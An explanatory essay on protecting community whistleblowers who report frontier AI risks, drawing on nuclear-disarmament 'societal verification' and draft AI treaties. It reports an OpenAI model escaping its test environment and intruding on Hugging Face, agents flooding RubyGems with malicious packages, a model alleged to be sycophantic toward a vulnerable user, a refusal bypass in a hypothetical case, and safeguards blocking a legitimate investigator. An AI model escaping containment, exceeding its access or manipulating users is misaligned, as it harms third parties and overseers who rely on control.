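# Community members as whistleblowers on risks from large AI models: protections and channels

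## Who counts as a community whistleblower

Whistleblowing means reporting serious wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to somebody who may be able to stop it. The usual whistleblower is an employee, such as an accountant who takes evidence of false books to a regulator. Most proposals for protecting whistleblowers in artificial intelligence (AI) also concern employees, specifically those of the companies that train the largest models. A community whistleblower is a person who reports a danger from one of these models but is not employed by the company that trained it. The term includes contractors, academic researchers, users, equipment suppliers and people who live next to a data centre. These people differ widely in what they know and in what a company can do to them if they speak.

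### Large AI models and the risks that come before release

A large AI model is a program whose abilities come from training rather than from instructions that engineers write. The developer (the company that trains the model) passes very large amounts of text, images and computer code through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Specialised chips in data centres adjust the weights until the network can answer questions, write software or analyse a scientific paper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses the term "foundation models" for such systems, which are expensive to produce and general enough to power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of them. Some developers let the public use a model only through their own services, while others publish the weights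 so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

Before releasing a model, the developer trains it, tests it and often uses it inside the company, and each stage carries its own danger. A thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model gets its abilities without the developer's controls. A model under test may also act outside the test. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation that the public had no access to, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

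Who is in a position to report depends on whether the model has been released. After release, anyone with an account can find a fault. While a model is still in training or internal use, mainly employees and the contractors who work alongside them can see its behaviour, which is why *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, treats whistleblowers as vital for finding dangers from internal deployment.

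### What separates whistleblowing from similar acts

Scholars of ethics define whistleblowing narrowly. In the textbook definition in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, a whistleblower is a member of an organisation who justifiably believes that serious moral or legal wrongdoing is occurring there and, intending to stop it, passes the information to a party they have no authority to contact. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, leaves motive out of the definition but requires a free choice to disclose to an external party and disloyalty to the organisation. Under either definition, users and neighbours cannot be whistleblowers, because they neither belong to the organisation nor owe it loyalty.

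Van Erp and Loyens (2018), in *Why External Witnesses Report Organizational Misconduct to Inspectorates*, call outsiders who report wrongdoing "bellringers". A bellringer discloses perceived wrongdoing under the control of an organisation to which he or she does not belong, and takes it to a party that can reasonably be expected to stop it or spread the news widely. The definition excludes journalists and publishers. One example is Harry Markopolos, a competitor of the fraudulent investment manager Bernard Madoff, who reported his suspicions to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Van Erp and Loyens cite a study of major US fraud cases between 1994 and 2006 in which clients and competitors accounted for 6.3 per cent of detections, compared with 7 per cent for the SEC.

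"Community whistleblower" may be a misuse of the word to an ethicist asking when disloyalty is justified. A legislator has the more practical problem of whether people will withhold useful information because they fear punishment. People who owe the company nothing can have that fear too, so the broader term is useful where the reporter has something to lose. Not every outsider is in that position, and van Erp and Loyens note that business people who report on other firms may suffer less personally than employees do.

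Several other kinds of report resemble whistleblowing, but the law often treats them differently. A complaint usually seeks a remedy for the person who makes it, such as a refund or a restored account, whereas a whistleblower reports harm to others or to the public. Both can use the same channel, however. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act provides a right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority when somebody infringes the Act, and such a complaint may contain exactly what a whistleblower would report.

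A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential material, whatever its purpose, so an engineer who sends product plans to a rival is a leaker but not a whistleblower. Even when the material concerns a danger, companies may dispute that the source is a whistleblower, and Transformer notes that they sometimes describe the source as a disgruntled employee. Journalists use the term loosely. Axios applied it to Jacob Coxon in the headline *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Coxon left the developer Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares in the company vested. In his resignation post, he warned that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This was a grave warning from a former insider, but it did not identify a particular act of wrongdoing, which the textbook definition requires.

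Someone who files a bug report tells a product's maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it, and need not accuse anyone. A researcher who tells only the developer is not even a bellringer, since bellringers go to an outside party. But the same finding can become a whistleblower's disclosure if the developer ignores it and the researcher takes it to a regulator. Researchers usually tell the maker first, but Bommasani and colleagues observe that AI models from different developers may share a vulnerability, so a report to one company can leave the others exposed.

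Finally, some laws require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, for example, requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents. An employee who files such a report as part of their job is not a whistleblower under Jubb's definition, which requires the disclosure to be voluntary. If the company files a false report or fails to file one, an employee who tells the authorities is a whistleblower.

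### Insiders, third-party workers and outsiders

Community members who might report on an AI developer are either third-party workers or outsiders. Third-party workers, such as contractors and external evaluators, are paid to build, test, supply or host a model but are not the developer's employees. Outsiders, such as independent researchers, users and neighbours of a data centre, have no working relationship with the developer. The developer's current and former employees are classed as insiders, not community members.

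Third-party workers can know as much as insiders. Edward Snowden, who made disclosures about the US National Security Agency, was a contractor, for example. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "third-party" differently. They call testers hired by a developer "second-party contractors" and keep "third-party" for evaluators with no commercial tie to the developer, most of whom are outsiders in the sense just given.

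The best argument for listening to community members is the same as the argument for relying on independent evaluators. Thousands of people are willing to examine models, far more than any company employs. They come from countries, professions and social groups that developers' staff seldom represent, so they notice different failures. They also have no commercial reason to play down what they find. However, outsiders see only a model's behaviour, and may mistake a harmless oddity for a danger or not know that the developer has already dealt with a problem. Having many independent observers makes it more likely that somebody notices a problem, but it doesn't make up for this missing information, so whoever receives a report still has to check it.

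### What a whistleblower law has to settle

Whistleblower protections are legal safeguards against retaliation, which is harm done to someone for reporting. A law that provides them has to specify whom it protects, which disclosures it covers, who can receive those disclosures, and which harms it protects against. Bommasani and colleagues discuss most of these choices for AI, starting from the US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers many federal employees.

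Whether to include contractors is a central question. Including them may increase accountability, but it costs more because developers may need additional reporting channels and legal arrangements for people who are not on their staff.

What a person reports matters just as much. Many existing laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but AI developers can take serious risks without breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. An employee who reports this may be right about the danger and still have no protection. They suggest that legislators consider covering more kinds of conduct, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

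Protection also tends to depend on where a person reports. A law may require them to go to the company's board or a particular government office, and they may lose its protection if they go straight to a newspaper. There are decent reasons for such rules in AI, since a careless disclosure could reveal trade secrets or teach readers how to misuse a model. But the rules only work if people can find out where to report.

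Employment law mainly addresses dismissal and demotion, but a ban on dismissal doesn't help someone the company never employed. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection, point out that a developer can suspend a researcher's account or withdraw access under its terms of service, and that independent researchers also risk a lawsuit. They concede that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason for cutting someone off, but worry that a company will use the same terms against a researcher who has found something inconvenient. A 2024 dispute at OpenAI showed that dismissal may not be the worst threat even for employees.

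### The Kokotajlo case and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed the agreement, described these terms in a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's website.

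Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher responsible for forecasting AI progress. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", saw little change, and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause and was prepared to lose his vested equity, which he estimated was worth about $1.7 million and which made up the vast majority of what he owned. After the news site Vox published Piper's findings in May, OpenAI said that it had never taken back vested equity and never would. It promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it. Publicity brought about the change, and Sayidali and colleagues judged that the law offered little protection.

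On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They also said that ordinary whistleblower law was of little use because many of the risks were not yet regulated.

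The signatories asked developers for four commitments:

- to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism through a person's vested economic benefits;
- to set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
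- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

These commitments cover only current and former employees, so a contractor who had seen the same evidence would have gained nothing from them. Yet one of Kokotajlo's stories suggests that people outside a company may notice what its internal checks miss. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. Microsoft denied that the Indian tests used any OpenAI model, so the story is weak evidence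 about what happened, but a board could plausibly learn of a test this way.

The debate has since moved to legislation. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and by August 2026 members of Congress had put forward several federal proposals, including an AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

### Three cases

Three hypothetical reporters make the differences between community members concrete.

In case A, an independent researcher with an ordinary account is testing a released model. The developer says the model will refuse to help with a certain dangerous task, such as cultivating a pathogen. The researcher finds a wording that gets past the refusal nearly every time. The researcher knows the wording, the model's answers and how often the method works, and can repeat the demonstration for anyone who doubts it. However, the researcher may lack the expertise to judge whether the answers would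 work in a laboratory, and cannot tell whether the developer already knows about the problem or whether criminals have found the same wording.

Case B concerns a contractor at a testing firm that a developer has hired to examine a model before release. The model does badly on several of the contractor's tests. Some weeks later the developer publishes a safety report without those results. The contractor knows what the tests measured, how the model performed and when the firm delivered the results, but not why the developer left them out. The developer may have hidden them, found a fault in the tests, or corrected the model and tested it again. Hardly anyone outside the two companies could notice the omission, because readers of the report see only what the developer chose to publish.

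In case C, a subcontractor's electrician is fitting out a large, plain building. It has far more power and cooling than a warehouse needs, and rows of racks for computing equipment. The operator has not declared the site to any authority. The electrician knows the address, electrical capacity, layout and delivery dates, but not what the machines will compute, which could be frontier model training or weather forecasts. The electrician may not know that the site is undeclared, since finding out would require checking official records. This witness is a third-party worker if the building will host a developer's model and an outsider if it will not, but perhaps nobody on the site will be willing to say which.

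## Citizen reporting in nuclear disarmament and in proposed AI treaties

Long before large AI models existed, campaigners for nuclear disarmament worried that a government would sign a treaty and then hide bombs or secretly build new ones. They wanted its citizens, people like the electrician in case C, to report violations to an international body. Researchers who draft AI treaties have since borrowed the idea. No nuclear disarmament treaty ever adopted it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But the nuclear writers explained their reasoning step by step, and most of the objections to citizen reporting apply to AI as well.

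### From Szilard to Rotblat

In 1946 the physicist Leo Szilard published an essay on whether an inspection system could avert an arms race. The idea that civil society should help monitor nuclear treaties goes back to this essay, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). In the 1950s American writers discussed the idea under names such as "inspection by the people" and "knowledge detection". Lewis Bohn wrote a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 1956, and Seymour Melman edited a book on inspection in 1958.

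In *World Peace Through World Law*, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted legal language for citizen reporting as part of their proposal to revise the United Nations (UN) Charter and create a UN Inspection Service. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it to the Service immediately, and no nation could penalise them for doing so. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding reporters and granting asylum to them and their families. Bohn's harsher proposal would require every participating government to make it a crime under its own law to break the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the international agency. A government that failed to publicise these laws would commit a major violation.

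Szilard returned to the subject in 1961 and proposed a tax-free reward of $1 million. The accused government would pay it and get the money back if the information proved wrong. An innocent government would therefore lose nothing in the end, though repeated false accusations could tie up its money for some time.

Interest in citizen reporting faded during the 1960s as hopes for general disarmament receded. Al-Sayed and colleagues add that Americans had become worried about spying, and that states were developing aircraft and satellites that could watch large nuclear facilities without citizens' help. The idea came back after the Cold War. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists, introduced the term "societal verification" in 1992. Iraq had recently shown why it might be needed, having run undeclared nuclear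 activities for years, mostly unseen by international inspectors.

### Rotblat's argument

*Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) defines the term as monitoring treaty compliance by means other than technology, with the whole community or large groups within it taking part.

First, technical inspection cannot be accurate enough. For other weapons, he wrote, inspection that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable. But in a world that has given up nuclear weapons, a state that kept even a few could blackmail the rest, so the error has to be nearly zero. He expected inspection methods to improve a great deal but doubted they would ever satisfy national security officials on their own.

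Second, a government can't maintain a hidden arsenal or prepare to build one without many specialists and complex facilities, and any of those specialists could report the violation. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation, so the government would risk exposure well before it had any weapons to benefit from.

Third, the law can make reporting both a right and a civic duty. A clause in the treaty would require each party to pass such a law, so that telling an international body about a secret weapons programme would no longer be treason. Rotblat accepted that this takes away some of a state's sovereignty, but replied that every treaty does, and that even the British House of Commons had conceded that European Community law took precedence. Television and newspaper advertisements would remind people of their duty and tell them whom to contact.

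Fourth, enough people will report. Rotblat thought people would do all they could to prevent a nuclear war, and an opinion poll supported him.

All four premises assume the future Rotblat was describing, in which states already regard the abolition of nuclear weapons as realistic and trust the UN to enforce it. This makes his scheme more plausible but less useful, because governments that trust each other enough to let an international agency collect secrets from their own citizens are probably the least likely to cheat.

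### Citizens and scientists as reporters

Rotblat distinguished two forms of societal verification. In citizens' reporting, members of the general public who happen to learn of a violation tell the international authority. In what he called "whistle blowing", scientists and technologists watch their own fields more systematically. Their organisations would keep a register of experts and note who had changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for new university projects that nobody could justify, recruitment of more young scientists than a project's declared purpose required, and large purchases of certain equipment.

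Rotblat's whistleblowers include many people whom an employment law would not cover, because a scientist who notices that a colleague has stopped publishing in journals may have no connection with the secret project. He believed that they could do this work without appearing to spy on their colleagues. This is hard to accept, because a register of colleagues' movements is a form of surveillance even if its purpose is good. The method also works only if secrecy is unusual enough for other scientists to notice, which is partly why Rotblat wanted governments to close or convert their weapons laboratories.

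Al-Sayed and colleagues instead distinguish people who work inside the nuclear complex from people who live with its effects. The second group might notice construction, the transport of nuclear material or changes in the local environment. People who live near a data centre are in much the same position.

### The 1958 poll

In 1958, the American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates abroad polled people in six countries. According to Rotblat, opinion in all six was decisively in favour of making it a citizen's duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. At least half of the respondents in each country said they would report such an attempt themselves. Men and women gave similar answers, but 84 per cent of scientists and engineers were willing to report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group.

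He relied too heavily on these figures. Scientists and engineers made up about 1.5 per cent of the samples, so the 84 per cent describes a small group. Respondents also risked nothing by saying yes, whereas a person who came across a secret weapons plant would have to think about prison, their career and their relatives, and might not be certain of what they had seen. The pollsters questioned a cross-section of the population, but a government staffing a secret project chooses people it expects to keep quiet. Even if 84 per cent of all scientists would report, the figure for those on the project could be far lower.

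All six countries were democracies, and Rotblat suggested repeating the survey in the former Soviet Union and in states with nuclear ambitions. The answers suggest that in 1958 many people saw nothing shameful in reporting on their own government. A reporting scheme would have little chance if most people found it repugnant, but the answers don't show how many people would actually report.

### The 2017 treaty and the Princeton workshop

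When governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, one proposal was to include a "Rotblat clause", which would have required societal verification and protected the people who took part. The negotiators did not agree to it. Al-Sayed and colleagues give no reason, but a government can favour disarmament and still not want its own citizens to report on it.

Since the 1980s, universities and campaign groups, most of them Western, have done a different kind of monitoring, using public documents and later commercial satellite images to work out what nuclear states are doing. In 2023 Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian organised a Princeton University workshop on how far this work fulfils Rotblat's vision. Their account, which they stress is not a consensus view of the participants, makes three criticisms that would also apply to AI.

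The most serious problem is that these groups look mainly at countries that the United States and its allies already regard as a threat. Official suspicion leads analysts to buy images of a particular site. They publish their findings, journalists report them and politicians call for an investigation, which raises new questions about the same country. Even if every analyst is honest and accurate, the overall picture can be lopsided because nobody examined the other countries as closely.

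Money, expertise and media attention are also concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe. Satellite companies vet customers, partly for their skill, and governments are often their largest buyers. People in poorer countries, who may already feel that others set the rules, have little reason to see demands for transparency as neutral.

It is also unclear how far anyone should trust the findings. Someone has to choose where to point a satellite's camera and interpret the shapes on the ground, so the picture is less conclusive than it looks. Human rights investigators can use international criminal law and a growing set of guidelines to turn such material into evidence, but nuclear analysts have no equivalent body of law. Using machine learning to sort the images may add to the problem, since there are few good examples to train it on and an adversary could plant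 misleading data.

Al-Sayed and colleagues suggest that an advocate of Rotblat's vision would want citizens to hold their own governments to account, and they warn that citizen reporting without this purpose may increase mistrust. An AI scheme could easily have the same effect. If nearly all the reports of hidden data centres came from American researchers studying Chinese sites, China would have good reason to see the scheme as an extension of US intelligence.

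### Article X of a draft AI treaty

The AI proposals come largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews were likely to be effective and could check a wide range of claims. Most of the other methods they surveyed needed years of research first.

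A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a complete draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above a set amount of computation and restricted research that could lead to superintelligence. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, a leading AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to quite small operations. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

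Article X of the draft, on whistleblowers, covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and "other persons with material information", as well as family members and close associates who help them or are at risk because of them. Whistleblowers must act in good faith and give the coalition or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, such as concealed chips, undeclared data centres, forbidden training or false declarations. Information about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction also counts.

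The proposed treaty would require governments to prevent almost every kind of retaliation, from dismissal and blacklisting to lawsuits, visa cancellation and imprisonment. Confidentiality agreements could not override the right to report, and a state that mistreated a whistleblower would violate the treaty. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum or humanitarian protection, and member states would arrange their travel. Scher and colleagues included these provisions because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does not protect informants from their own governments.

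This would be a great improvement for the electrician in case C. An undeclared data centre is one of the listed violations, and it wouldn't matter whether the electrician counted as a contractor, a supplier or a person with information. The testing contractor in case B might qualify if the developer's safety report was a declaration under the treaty. The researcher in case A probably would not, because finding a way round a released model's refusals doesn't reveal forbidden training or hidden chips, and it would be hard to argue that the flaw is a serious risk of human extinction. Because the treaty is about how companies build models, it would not cover much of what users discover.

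Article X also differs from the nuclear proposals in creating a right to report but no duty. Bohn would have made it a crime not to report. A duty has one advantage for reporters, who can tell angry colleagues that the law required them to report. But it would also expose thousands of frightened or uncertain people to prosecution, and it's not obvious that this would produce better information.

A report under Article X could lead to a challenge inspection, in which the host country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, has to approve the inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of a site on its own territory. Another version of the text, published online as *Article X*, requires only a majority, but in a council of two a majority is both votes, so each country would keep its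 veto until more states joined. Even without a veto, states may be reluctant to request inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, and that no state has ever requested one.

### Whistleblowers as a layer of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper without formal peer review, written mainly at RAND and drawing on 18 interviews with experts. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices to monitor the chips. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Rotblat wanted citizens to fill the gap that technology left, whereas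 Baker and colleagues hope that each layer, if states fully implemented it, could verify compliance by itself. But they describe the effectiveness of whistleblowers as unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

Many people usually take part in developing a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the developers' own papers and found 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many others who could report something, such as builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' staff.

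The harder problem is letting these people talk safely. A state determined to cheat may film its researchers at work or tamper with their computers, and encrypted messages would not protect them from that. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the inspected side regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would go and stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not reveal who had spoken.

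During the visit, inspectors could show employees the declarations that concern their own work. This would help because somebody may know a fact that contradicts an official declaration without realising that it matters. The electrician in case C, for example, would see that the building was missing from the list of declared sites.

The programme is narrower than Article X, however, because it is designed for employees of developers, data centres and their suppliers. Baker and colleagues point out that the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud company AWS each employ about 100,000 people, so inspectors could see only the most relevant of them. The rest might have to communicate anonymously over the internet. The programme does not include users or neighbours, although they consider public information, such as social media posts, a useful supplement.

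### How the number of witnesses affects detection

These proposals put so much weight on the size of the workforce because a report becomes more likely as more people know about a violation. Suppose n people know about a violation and each reports it with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that all n stay silent is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

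Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance, q, of reporting. If ten people know, the chance of at least one report is about 18 per cent. If 200 know, it is about 98 per cent. The result is sensitive to q. If q is only 0.1 per cent, the chance with 200 people falls to about 18 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, and a competent violator will try to prevent this, for example by dividing the work into compartments. If two hundred people work on a secret project but only ten understand what it is for, n is ten. Secrecy also allows the violator to select those ten for their loyalty, which lowers q.

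Fear is a different problem because it affects everybody at once. Imagine that there is an even chance that the government has frightened the whole workforce into silence. If it has, nobody reports. If it has not, each person reports with a probability of 4 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but the outcome is very different:

| People who know | Chance of a report if each decides independently | Chance of a report if fear is shared |
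|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

With ten people, shared fear hardly changes the chance of a report. With 200, it halves the chance, and adding more people would never raise it above 50 per cent. People may also wait for one another, each assuming that somebody braver will speak first. A large workforce is therefore much less of a safeguard than the simple formula predicts, particularly where a safeguard matters most. The compulsory visits in Baker and colleagues' plan are meant to address shared fear, while showing people the declarations is a way round compartments.

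Distributed training may increase or reduce the number of people who could report a violation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, counts whistleblowing among the most effective ways to catch a developer that spreads training over many small sites, because a large, dispersed operation is more exposed to people who might report it. The chance of a report also grows the longer the operation runs. If each of ten people independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting in any given year, the chance of at least one report rises from 18 per cent after one year to 33 per cent after two. However, a technician who looks after one small site may not know that it is part of a larger operation.

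Forbidden research is harder to catch than forbidden training. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A handful of people could do such work in an office. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people to report anything. Baker and colleagues reply that some people would probably remain, such as the leaders who give orders and the workers who build and maintain data centres. If they are right, automation would make electricians and suppliers more important as witnesses, and researchers less so.

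### Closed states, loyalty and secrets

Shared fear is likely to be worst in a dictatorship, and critics of citizen reporting have long asked who would dare to report there. Rotblat answered with the example of Iraq under Saddam Hussein. He argued that if Iraq refused to join the treaty once nearly every other nation had signed, other states would take this as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, where its citizens could report violations.

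The reply is only partly convincing. An office is of little use if the secret police photograph everyone who enters, and a dictator could sign the treaty and then threaten the families of anyone who used it. The AI proposals address these dangers by requiring every relevant employee to visit and by extending asylum to relatives. But compulsory visits need the inspected state's cooperation, and asylum helps only people who can get out. Baker and colleagues admit that a major state effort to divide up the work and secure its employees' loyalty might still succeed. The problem also arises outside dictatorships. Rotblat's examples of people whom governments had punished for following their conscience included both the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov and Mordechai Vanunu, who went to prison for revealing Israel's nuclear programme.

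Loyalty can keep people silent even when they have nothing to fear. Rotblat observed that children don't tell on their siblings and that trade unionists shun those who inform on them. He thought loyalties had expanded from the family to the nation because larger groups offered more security. Nuclear weapons, he argued, now made loyalty to mankind necessary. It's a fine ideal, but he gave little reason to think it would prevail over patriotism in a crisis.

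Scher and colleagues argue more modestly that people working on a secret AI project may themselves be afraid of superintelligence, and that protection would make it less risky for them to act on that fear. This seems plausible for some, but others will have joined because they believe a rival country is about to build it first, and they may regard reporting as the more dangerous choice. Money might persuade a few, but Scher and colleagues left rewards out of their draft, noting that other states could see such rewards as paying citizens to defect. Writing alone a year later, Scher was more willing to recommend strong incentives and pointed to existing reward schemes in finance.

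The last objection is that a person who reports a violation may give away legitimate secrets. Rotblat had little sympathy for this objection because he considered secrecy in science pernicious. Writers who propose AI treaties cannot dismiss it so easily. Rivals would like to steal model weights and training methods, and publishing them would spread the dangerous capability that the treaty was meant to contain.

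Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to agree in advance on what inspectors may ask and what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look for more, but could not hand over a model, its data or its code except through a technology that keeps them confidential. If an inspector pressed for commercial secrets, the employee could tell the employer. These limits would make the scheme easier for governments to accept. But inspectors would have only a brief verbal account, which they would need to confirm by other means, and the accused state would have time to prepare for their arrival.

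## What people outside a developer can see

People outside a developer can learn a lot about how a released model behaves and about the harm it does to other people's computers. They can seldom see a model in training, and they can almost never find out what the developer knew about a danger or when. Supporters of community reporting on AI are therefore only partly right to assume that some outsiders will know what there is to report. Rotblat similarly took for granted that some citizens would know about a secret weapons programme, though he worried about whether they would dare to report it.

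### How a released model behaves

Anyone with an account can save a conversation with a model, and others can often repeat it. The researcher in case A, who found a wording that gets past a model's refusals, could therefore show a regulator the problem instead of only alleging it, provided the testing itself did not lead to legal trouble.

Users also use models in situations that the developer may not have tested. In July 2026, while investigating a break-in, Hugging Face asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the intruder's activity. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. It described the problem as a side effect of safeguards that mostly affects people who are under attack, and not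 as an argument against having them.

Large numbers of users are particularly good at finding rare faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, whereas a million users who hold one conversation each will see it about ten times. But each of those ten people has only one transcript, which the developer could dismiss as a fluke or a forgery, and only someone who collected all ten would recognise a pattern.

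It is harder to show that a model behaves well than that it behaves badly. If a model fails once in every hundred attempts, a researcher who tries 300 times still has about a 5 per cent chance of never seeing a failure. The developer may also change the model overnight, so that nobody can repeat an earlier test.

Transcripts also reveal little about what the developer knew or intended, as recent lawsuits against OpenAI illustrate. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven suits filed in California in November 2025 claim the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In a later case, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built the same model to keep users talking and that it exploited what it learned about one man's deteriorating mental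 state. His chat history could support the allegations about what the model told him, but not those about what OpenAI knew. For the latter, the complaint relies on a warning from the company's safety researchers that safety had come second to "shiny products".

### Published promises and published reports

Outsiders can also compare what a developer promised with what it says it did. California's SB 53 makes this easier. According to Fortune (2026), the law requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce potentially catastrophic risks. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

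In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and accused the company of breaking the law. The framework requires special safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level of risk, and the group claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it (Fortune, 2026).

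OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs ["in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, as Fortune quotes it].

This allegation did not require a leak, and anyone can check it by reading the same documents. Comparing documents can establish that a report does not match a promise, but it rarely establishes that a model is dangerous. OpenAI may have had safeguards that it did not describe, and a company that describes its safeguards in detail may have ones that do not work. The comparison also depends on the promise being clear, and this dispute is about the meaning of a sentence. If a developer can explain after an accusation that it meant something else by its framework, the framework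 is a poor standard, whichever side is right.

Other mismatches, such as the missing test results in case B, never appear in public at all.

### Harm to other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. When agents act outside the developer's network, they leave traces on other people's computers, and the owners may notice these traces before the developer does.

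Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. Its monitoring software had raised the alarm, and its staff used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could say which parts of its systems the intruder had reached and that the intruder was an autonomous agent system. According to Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face tuvo una fase* (2026), OpenAI noticed unusual activity involving its own credentials on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

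Hugging Face did not know whose agents were behind the attack. It suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither guess was right. OpenAI had been testing its own models with their refusals reduced, and one of them was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype is an exception to the rule that outsiders see only released models, but they saw it only because OpenAI had failed to contain it, so any warning from them would have come late.

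The attack on RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby, is better evidence for community reporting. On 11 May, agents began flooding it with malicious packages, and RubyGems had to suspend new sign-ups for several days. Its operators could not see where the attack came from. In September, the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit group of AI safety researchers, attributed it to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* lists some of the group's evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had opened 49 of the same files as agents the group had already linked to OpenAI.

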